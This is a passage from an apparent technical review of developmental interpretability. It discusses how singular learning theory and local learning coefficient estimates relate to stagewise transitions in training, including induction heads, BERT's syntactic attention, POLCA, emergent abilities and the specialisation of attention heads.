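Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, therefore, each transition in training should have an antecedent, meaning that the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some n. The posterior may also switch between solutions without a corresponding transition in training.

If we ignore the constants, a drop in loss has an antecedent exactly when the LLC rises. A new solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC would have the higher posterior probability at every n, so the posterior would never switch. With the constants included, Chen and colleagues found likely antecedents for six of the eight kinds of transition. The other two were inconclusive because their crossovers would occur at small n, where slight changes in the estimates can remove them.

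Six out of eight is weaker support than it may seem, because an antecedent only requires two solutions to swap places in the ranking, and neither has to be at the top. By the formula, the pentagon with a constant overtakes the plain pentagon near n = 1,600, but the hexagon has ranked above both since about n = 600, so the bulk of the posterior never moves from one pentagon to the other. Gradient descent made that move with 1,000 examples, a number at which the plain pentagon still ranks higher in the posterior. The number of examples in the theory therefore doesn't correspond to time in training, even when both processes pass through the same pair of solutions.

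Grokking is also hard to explain this way. In Cullen and colleagues' modular addition runs, the estimated LLC fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose. If the general solution is simpler and fits at least as well, the posterior should favour it from the start, so the long delay must come from the training process.

### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy's objection that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, applies to all of this. She suggested that the theory might be extended to an algorithm that computers can run, such as a form of MCMC that approaches Bayesian inference in the limit. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the algorithm takes to settle, much as the LLC determines how many examples are needed.

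That time matters because a procedure designed to sample from the posterior can get stuck, even in the toy model, which has 18 weights. Chen and colleagues' sampler stopped working at n = 4,000. Most of its six chains started near the pentagon with a constant and rarely left, and only one found the hexagon.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* already gives the usual reply, that the same loss landscape governs both the posterior and gradient descent. In the toy model, this is correct about where training pauses, since the same polygons account for both the posterior's phases and the plateaus in training. But a shared landscape does not determine the route or timing of the transitions. Chen and colleagues themselves say that transitions in the posterior and those in training have no necessary relation.

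Some researchers have tried to close the gap with theory. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD's long-run behaviour as diffusion through a porous medium whose geometry the learning coefficient describes, and reports experiments that agree with the model. It leaves adaptive optimisers, which usually train language models, to future work. Most work in the field treats the gap as an empirical question. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland, an author of the 2023 proposal, describes much of the research as checking how far predictions from the Bayesian setting hold for SGD.

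### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, first posted January 2026) describes the most extensive check outside ordinary prediction tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Because there are no correct answers to predict, Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the policy's average reward. They define a generalised posterior that weights each policy by exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of episodes seen so far. Those episodes came from the agent's earlier behaviour, so when estimating a candidate policy's regret, they reweight each episode by how likely that policy would have been to produce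 it.

They prove that the free energy formula holds for this posterior with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode's return can exceed the optimal policy's expected return from the same starting point. This is true when actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are partly random. They use the formula to predict that, in ordinary training, regret will fall in sudden drops between plateaus and the LLC will rise at each drop.

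The environment is a grid with 11 × 11 open cells, where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The longer the mouse takes, the smaller its reward. In the main experiment, the cheese is at a random location with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. Although the environment is small, the agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers.

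Training went through three main stages. At first the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is, even into a wall. Next it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese is. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates in the three stages were 28, 126 and 329.

The researchers chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions. When they penalized delay less and put the cheese in random places at least as often as in these runs, the mouse skipped the middle stage and went directly from the first policy to the last. In every run, the LLC also drifted downwards late in the final stage, while the policy hardly changed. This agrees with the theory, in which simpler solutions are favored among equally good ones, but the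 change is gradual, so someone looking only for transitions would miss it.

These results extend the opposing staircases to a new kind of learning and a much larger network. They do not answer Kosoy's objection, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between their posterior and SGD an open challenge. Their evidence on this point is thinner than the toy model's in one respect, because they did not sample the posterior in the gridworld and so have no measured Bayesian transition to compare with those in training. A rival explanation is that rising complexity comes from the dynamics of gradient descent, without any appeal to a posterior. Chen and colleagues cite work on deep linear networks, where gradient descent moves from one saddle point to the next and complexity increases along the way.

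If training in the example run had stopped at about checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues point out that the corner policy, being simpler, may be the better choice under the free energy formula for the amount of data seen so far. In that case, further optimisation on the same data would not remove it. Their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the usual one, too little optimisation, because each training step used new episodes, so the amount of data grew along with the amount of training.

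## Induction heads: a transition found from a model's behaviour

In the toy model of superposition, researchers could list the possible solutions in advance and then watch for transitions between them, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The best-known transition in language models was found from their behaviour. Over a short stretch early in training, they become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked this change to a circuit of two attention heads.

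### The circuit

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B. The natural continuation is C, because C followed B last time. A transformer can predict C in two steps. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current token's residual stream. The vector at C now records that this token is C and that the previous token was B. In a later layer, an induction head attends from the final B to any position whose vector records B as the previous token. The only such position is C, so the head copies C and raises C's logit.

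The circuit needs two layers because the strength of attention between two tokens depends only on their two vectors, and the vector at C contains nothing about B until the previous-token head has acted. The procedure works for any tokens, even in random sequences that never occurred in training.

Olsson and colleagues could not yet read the circuit off the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by a behavioural test on repeated random sequences. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises that token's logit. This definition can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a version in which the first head passes on the position of the current token's earlier occurrence and the second attends one place further along. Some heads that pass the test also do more than copy. In a model with 13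 billion weights, one of them attended to the matching words when the same text appeared in English, French and German.

### What changed during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and a larger series ran from 13 million to 13 billion weights. To measure how much a model gains from context, they defined the in-context learning score:

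score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Later tokens are usually easier to predict, so the score is negative, and its size measures the gain. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats early in training and about 0.4 nats afterwards (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

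Most of this change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in a curve that otherwise levelled off steadily. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Predictions for single words changed as expected from a copying circuit. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

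Even so, the shared timing could have another cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other circuits possible at the same time. The timing is also known only roughly for the larger models, because the researchers saved checkpoints at doubling intervals, and the gap between neighbouring checkpoints is about as long as the window itself.

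They therefore changed when the circuit could form. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. In the first layer of an ordinary transformer, the key at C describes only C. In their "smeared key" models, each key also includes some of the previous one:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The key at C can now contain information about B, so one layer is enough for induction. As expected if induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models now improved too, and two-layer models improved earlier than before.

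This is much stronger evidence than shared timing, but it covers only models with one or two layers. The change also gives every head access to the preceding token, which could help other mechanisms that use pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, and that larger models may have others.

Their ablations support the same conclusion. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the evidence was only suggestive, and they did not run ablations on the larger series because of the cost. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the model with 13 billion weights therefore rests largely on that model's resemblance to small ones.

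The in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the largest one, and it stays there for the rest of training, so the mechanism behind it could change without the score showing it. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which induction heads turn into function vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. They also note that stages in the LLC coincide with the formation of such structures.

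### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the transition in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could not solve the task by memorising them. Accuracy stayed at 50% while the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

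Several second-layer heads became induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, because the others made up for the loss.

Singh and colleagues saw a sudden drop in the loss even when they trained networks with a single second-layer head. This suggests that the sudden jump has a different explanation from the one Barez and colleagues give. They attribute it to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually, but a sum of gradual curves is also gradual.

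They traced the drop to three parts of the circuit: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. To study one part, they clamped the others, fixing their activations at the correct values from the start of training. The loss fell smoothly when the network had only copying left to learn, and almost smoothly when it had only matching left. When two or more parts had to develop together, the sudden drop returned.

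This happens because the parts multiply. In a simplified version of the toy model, the output is the product abc of the three parts' strengths, and the target is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, which is 90 times faster. Each strength therefore grows slowly while the others are small, and all three speed up once they have all grown a little.

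This explanation also accounts for differences in when the jump occurs. Adding more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that three quantities are enough. It uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small transformer, three of which together form an induction head. Training only those three gave nearly the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop.

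An easier solution can also prolong the plateau. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned to predict sequences in which the next symbol depends on the current one. They first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the context, and later switched rapidly to the frequency of each pair. The evidence suggests that using single-symbol frequencies delayed the switch to pairs.

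### Transitions that the average loss hides

The induction bump is visible in the average loss because text is full of repetition, but a skill that matters for fewer tokens could appear without visibly changing that average. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of scaling, in which a network learns many separate skills, each possibly abruptly, and some skills are useful far more often than others.

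Suppose the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k², and the network learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/n. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, which would be hard to see on a loss curve.

A smooth curve can therefore hide many transitions, but it can also reflect gradual learning, which Fu and colleagues saw in the number features of a language model. Telling the two apart requires finer measurements. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across runs.

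### Syntactic attention in BERT

Researchers can also look for a particular structure. BERT is a transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT from three random starts and measured how well its attention patterns recovered the grammatical links in sentences.

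In every run, this measure rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Slightly later, while the loss was still dropping, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair of similar sentences a higher probability. A single drop in the loss therefore contained two transitions, one in the model's structure and one in its behaviour.

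To find out whether the second depends on the first, they added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

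When the penalty was in place throughout training, the model's grammar never suddenly improved. This is evidence that syntactic attention helps cause the improvement, but the penalty applies to attention between linked words whatever its purpose, so it may have blocked more than grammar. Encouraging syntactic attention did not help. The model with the lowest loss was one in which the researchers had briefly suppressed it, though this advantage faded with longer training.

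The penalised models went through their own early transition at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty during that transition produced worse models than lifting it before or after. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 proposal to intervene in training while a structure is forming.

Syntactic attention and induction heads may be part of one broader event. Aoyama and Wilcox, in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), use both as markers of one early transition in language models. Barez and colleagues report that the models' predictions match human reading times best around this transition, and that the match then declines even as the models get better at predicting text.

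### Finding transitions without naming a skill first

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that groups tokens by how their losses change during training. Researchers do not have to choose a skill in advance. Predicting one token can take several skills, so POLCA also splits each token's loss into parts that belong to different directions in weight space.

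The method begins by choosing the directions. At regular checkpoints, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to those already chosen. For each token and each direction b, it then estimates how much of the change in the token's loss came from movement along b. To a first approximation, this is

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

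with a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives every token one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the tokens with similar curves, separately for each direction, so the same token can belong to several groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model's predictions for each digit of the answer improve at different times, so ordinary loss curves are enough to sort tokens by digit, but not to isolate the tokens that involve a carry. In the best group from ordinary loss curves, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. The researchers counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. By that criterion, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the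 groups from ordinary loss curves.

Both comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. POLCA makes groups for dozens of directions, so it has many more chances to produce a pure one, and even random directions gave a group with 90% carries. Random directions found hidden breakthroughs in only 3% of groups, so the choice of directions does matter for finding them. But the criterion dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The 35.5% figure therefore counts late changes, which may be gradual.

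In a language model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions studied had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its curve along one direction changed abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. The researchers based the descriptions on parts of speech and their own reading of examples, and they did not use ablation to test whether the tokens in a group depend on the same circuit. POLCA would be difficult to use on larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

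### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the score?

Many reports of sudden abilities compare fully trained models of different sizes. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance, while models above a certain size do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. Schaeffer and colleagues were addressing such comparisons when they argued that the choice of metric produces the jumps.

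Take again an answer that is ten tokens long, and suppose that the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Fully correct answers | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The share of fully correct answers makes it seem that the two smallest models lack an ability that the two largest have, but the number of wrong tokens shows steady improvement. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, though Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some real discontinuities could exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities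 emergent?* (2025) explains that they argued that an ability is not unpredictable if a smooth quantity underlies it, but did not reject all-or-nothing scores. Such a score may be right for a computer program that either runs or fails.

This explains sudden jumps in scores on long answers marked all or nothing, but not the induction transition, because the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses and has no pass mark. Angelica Chen and colleagues also found that the transitions in BERT remained when they used continuous measures, and in grokking the loss on unseen examples itself drops suddenly.

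Both kinds of jump come from multiplication, but it happens in different places. When a grader requires ten correct tokens, the score is the product of ten probabilities that may each be improving gradually, and a finer score removes the jump. In the induction circuit, the multiplication happens inside the network and slows the learning of every part, so the loss itself stays flat and then falls.

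The evidence on model size is less clear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures. These were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only once the training loss fell below a threshold. Even so, the threshold could make the ability easier to forecast, because researchers can often predict a larger model's training loss from smaller models.

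Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which models trained from different random starts split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If the share of high-scoring models grows with model size, the average score rises smoothly even though hardly any model scores near the average.

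## Locating stages and attention heads by the geometry of the loss

POLCA finds transitions without a list of skills by sorting the losses on individual tokens. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require such a list either. It summarizes the loss landscape around a checkpoint in one number. Researchers can plot this number over a training run and investigate what was happening inside the network wherever the curve changes direction. They can also estimate the LLC for a single attention head.

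### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the losses of nearby weight settings, in four steps:

1. Take a checkpoint, w*, and measure its loss.
2. Starting from w*, change the weights many times in small, partly random steps that favour low losses and pull the weights back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited, and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply this rise in loss by the sample size, n, and the inverse temperature, β.

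As a formula, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss at w*)

If the weights have a lot of freedom, most small changes to them raise the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

The random steps come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added noise. At each step, the weights change by

−(ε/2) × (nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)) + noise

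where g is the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples and the noise has variance ε. In the long run, if the steps are small, the weights visit each setting roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, with an extra penalty for distance from w*.

| Setting | What it controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | How strongly the sampler favours low losses | High values require smaller steps and longer runs |
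| γ | The strength of the pull back to w* | If it is too weak, the weights escape to a better solution |
| ε | The size of the steps and of the noise | Large steps make the estimate explode, and small ones leave it unfinished |
| Chains and steps | The number and length of the independent random walks | Short walks explore too little |

A model with two weights shows why the multiplication works. Suppose the loss is u² + v⁴, which has an LLC of 3/4, and there is no pull. The sampler's long-run average of u² is 1/(2nβ), and its average of v⁴ is 1/(4nβ). If nβ is 21.7, the loss rises by 0.023 + 0.0115 = 0.0345 on average, and multiplying this by nβ gives the LLC, 0.75. For neural networks, the method relies on a result of Watanabe's. If β is 1/log n, the average of n times the loss is nL + λ log n to leading order, where L is the loss at w*. Subtracting nL and dividing by log n leaves λ.

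The pull distorts the result. If γ is 100 in this example, u contributes only 0.15 instead of 0.5. If the loss rose as 100u² instead of u², u would contribute 0.49 with the same γ. The true LLC is the same in both cases, but an estimate with a strong pull depends on how steeply the loss rises.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the pull ad hoc. It proposes a different measure of local volume, based on how much the network's outputs change instead of how much its loss rises. This measure doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and a few samples give a reasonable estimate, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data to settle.

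### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the estimator to divide training runs into stages. Their language model had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about three million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens, which took about six GPU-hours. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU-hours.

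They set nβ to 21.7, using the batch size of 100 in place of n. With five million training sequences, the standard temperature would have made nβ about 324,000, which requires very small steps and long chains. If the loss at a checkpoint is 3.2 nats and the sampled weights average 4.7, the estimate is 21.7 × 1.5, or about 33. The sampled weights in this example predict text much worse than the checkpoint does, so an estimate of this size describes a fairly wide neighbourhood, although the LLC is defined by what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

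To find the stages, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. The idea comes from the Bayesian theory, in which the posterior stays in one region before moving to another. Each plateau marks the boundary between two stages. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for "nearly zero". Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without any information about language.

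The researchers then measured the model's behaviour and its attention heads to find out what had changed in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using word order |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Previous-token heads develop |
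| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | mostly levels off | No significant change found |

The boundaries between stages are less sharp than the table suggests. The previous-token heads kept developing through LM4, and the heads of the later induction circuit began to connect in LM2, before any measurable change in behaviour. The researchers chose what to measure, partly based on earlier work on the same kind of model, so they could have missed other changes.

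The second network, with about 50,000 weights, learned regression from examples in its context. Each sequence contained pairs of an input x and an output y, where y was t·x plus noise and t was a hidden vector fixed for that sequence. The network had to predict each y from the earlier pairs. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict zero, the best prediction that ignores the context. Between then and about step 40,000, it learned to use the context. The LLC fell during the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000. In those stages, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

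The fall in the LLC may be partly due to a collapse in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector and multiply every dimension by a learned weight. Many of these weights went to zero in the last such layer, even without weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights. The network then read its answer from only a few dimensions, so later weights that act on the other dimensions stopped mattering, which lowers the LLC. Strictly, this explanation holds only if the weights are exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the fall it accounts for. They have no detailed explanation for the fall in the language model's LM3 stage.

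Falling LLCs are a problem for the theory, as they are in grokking, because an ideal posterior would have given the simpler solution more weight from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the stages where the LLC falls may come from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

The pull makes the estimate depend on steepness, but the regression network provides evidence that the stages do not simply reflect changes in curvature. Standard curvature measures revealed only one of the network's four stage boundaries, and from about step 20,000 they fell while the estimated LLC was still rising. The LLC is defined at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. The estimates were still stable when the pull was strong enough, but nobody has a theoretical explanation for this.

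Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments from five random starts and found similar stages. The evidence is still only that changes in the landscape's geometry coincide with changes in the network. They did not alter the geometry to see whether the network would develop differently, and they leave establishing a causal connection to future work. The 2025 journal version dropped the word "drives" from its title, which is now "Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers".

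### Solutions that form and then disappear

A network can also learn a general method and later abandon it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using the same kind of regression task. They drew each sequence's hidden vector from a fixed list of M vectors, which they call tasks, instead of generating a new one for every sequence. The network can then either memorise the list and identify which task fits the context, or use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the hidden vector from the examples and works for any task.

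Suppose x and t are single numbers, the list contains only t = 2 and t = −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 1.6. With the experiments' noise variance of 0.125, the memorising method gives almost all the probability to t = 2, while ridge regression estimates t as 1.6/1.125, about 1.42. The memorising method's answer is better if the task came from the list, but ridge regression is much closer if the task is a new one with t = 1.5.

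Carroll and colleagues trained networks with 2.65 million weights on lists of tasks of different lengths and tested them on new tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks on the list, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network memorised the list. With 362 or more tasks, the network approached ridge regression and stayed there. They also compared the networks' predictions on sequences from one task that was on every list. Among the networks that memorised their lists, those with longer lists moved further towards ridge regression's predictions before memorising.

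They explain this with the tradeoff between loss and LLC. Memorising always gives the lowest loss on the training tasks, but memorising a longer list takes a more complex network. With a short list, memorising is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network learns it directly. With a list of intermediate length, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so the network learns it first and later switches to memorising. With a long list, the difference in accuracy is so small that the network doesn't switch during training.

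The LLC estimates partly support this. Among the networks that had memorised their lists, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the detour began. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which the explanation doesn't predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorised their lists incompletely. They also measured only finished networks, so their value for ridge regression comes from networks with very long lists, not from a network passing through this solution on its way to another.

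The theory also predicts that networks trained on any finite list of tasks should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorising the list, because memorising is always slightly more accurate. The networks with long lists never switched. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks or needed more training, or gradient descent may follow a different rule from the posterior. Carroll and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct.

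### The LLC of a single head

The LLC of a whole network can show that something changed but not which component, so *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines it in two ways. For the weight-refined LLC, SGLD varies the weights of one component and holds the rest fixed, so the estimate measures how precisely the data determine that component. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. The two can be combined, for example to measure one head on code.

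Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. They first classified the heads by their attention patterns and by which predictions worsened most when they ablated each head. Two were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other eleven were multigram heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "prevent" followed a few words later by "from".

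The heads' LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape and height, the groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, the algorithm clearly separated the two induction heads from the multigram heads. Heads with higher LLCs in that layer tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower LLCs followed simple rules such as copying or closing brackets.

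The match is less impressive than it sounds because each layer has only eight curves. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, since standard measures of cluster quality did not work well on so few curves. The first division of the first layer put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. In three further training runs, groups based on the original run sorted most heads correctly. This is better evidence because the researchers did not refit the groups to the new runs.

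On general text, the two induction heads finished training with nearly the same data-refined LLC, but on code one of them had a much higher value. This suggested that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head, and the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves on code also suggested that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other, and ablations during training supported this.

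### The multigram circuit

In the same model, Wang and colleagues found a circuit that nobody had described before. A single attention head can predict some simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to work together. The model behaved much like a one-layer transformer until about stage LM3, so the researchers expected that if heads in the two layers did work together, they would start around then.

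They trained a separate one-layer transformer and estimated each head's LLC again, using the difference between the two-layer and one-layer models' predictions as the loss. Because a one-layer model can learn only the simpler multigrams, a falling LLC suggests that a head holds less information about them.

From about LM3, the values for the first layer's multigram heads fell sharply relative to their ordinary LLCs. The previous-token heads showed a similar relative fall, but this is explained by the new role they had taken on. The fall in the multigram heads was harder to explain, because ablations showed that they still helped to predict multigrams at the end of training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams themselves and had begun to supply information to the second layer.

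Several other measurements supported this. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped complete words such as "transformation". By the end of training, it instead affected many of the same closing brackets as a bracket-matching head in the second layer. Another first-layer head at first helped predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago", but a second-layer head later did this instead.

The most direct test used path patching, which changes the information passing from one component to another while leaving other routes alone. The researchers ablated the first layer's multigram heads only in the input to the bracket-matching head. On sentences with nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at the stage when they expected the first layer's role to change. On sentences with unnested brackets, it did some harm during LM4 but had only a small effect by the end of training. The weights also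 changed as expected during LM4, with the second layer's multigram heads beginning to read more from the directions that the first layer's multigram heads write to.

The LLC singled out a group of heads whose role had changed for no obvious reason. The researchers proposed that the layers cooperate and chose the one-layer model as a comparison, so the discovery was not automatic. The path patching also tested only one second-layer head, on artificial sentences with brackets. The evidence that the other multigram heads belong to the same circuit comes mainly from the weights and from examples of multigrams that moved between layers.

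Ablation scores alone also distinguished several types of head and were quicker to compute. They picked out one unusual first-layer head better than the LLC did, while the LLC distinguished the code-specialised induction head more clearly. Wang and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary. They caution that nobody knows the true LLC of these heads, so they trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

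### Why nobody has predicted a transition this way

All of these studies analysed saved checkpoints after training had ended, so they don't change Barez and colleagues' conclusion that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in advance. The successful prediction about the induction head's specialisation concerned what the head does, not when it would form.

Hoogland and colleagues' method for finding boundaries is also hard to use during training, because it smooths the whole curve and a plateau within a longer rise can be recognised only after the curve starts to climb again. A plateau also doesn't indicate what will form next.

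The LLC falls during LM3, soon before induction heads form, but such a fall is not a reliable warning that they are about to form. Some of Wang and colleagues' repeat runs had no such fall in the whole model's LLC, although every run developed at least one induction head. Hoogland and colleagues also saw a fall in a one-layer model shortly before a bump in its loss, although an ordinary one-layer model cannot form the induction circuit.

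Carroll and colleagues' explanation comes closer to a forecast, because it relates the order in which two solutions appear to their losses and LLCs. To predict the step at which one replaces the other, researchers would need to know both solutions in advance. They would also need to know how training time corresponds to the number of examples in the Bayesian formula, and that correspondence is unknown.

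Barez and colleagues find the same weakness in nearly all evidence for early warnings from a network's internals. Some methods do forecast behaviour successfully, but they don't use the LLC. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. This let them predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Such a forecast requires choosing the ability beforehand, whereas the LLC is appealing because it might reveal a change nobody thought to test for.

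## Susceptibilities: inferring structure from responses to changed data

A local learning coefficient (LLC) gives one number for each attention head, which is not enough to tell what the head does. Researchers saw the difference between the two induction heads in the three-million-weight language model only when they changed the data from general text to code. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a method on such changes in *Structural Inference*. They estimate how each head would respond if the data shifted slightly towards another kind of text, and infer from the pattern of responses which heads work together.

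### The idea from physics

Physicists study materials this way when they cannot inspect individual atoms. For example, they apply a weak magnetic field and measure how much the magnetisation changes. The ratio of that change to the field is the magnetic susceptibility.

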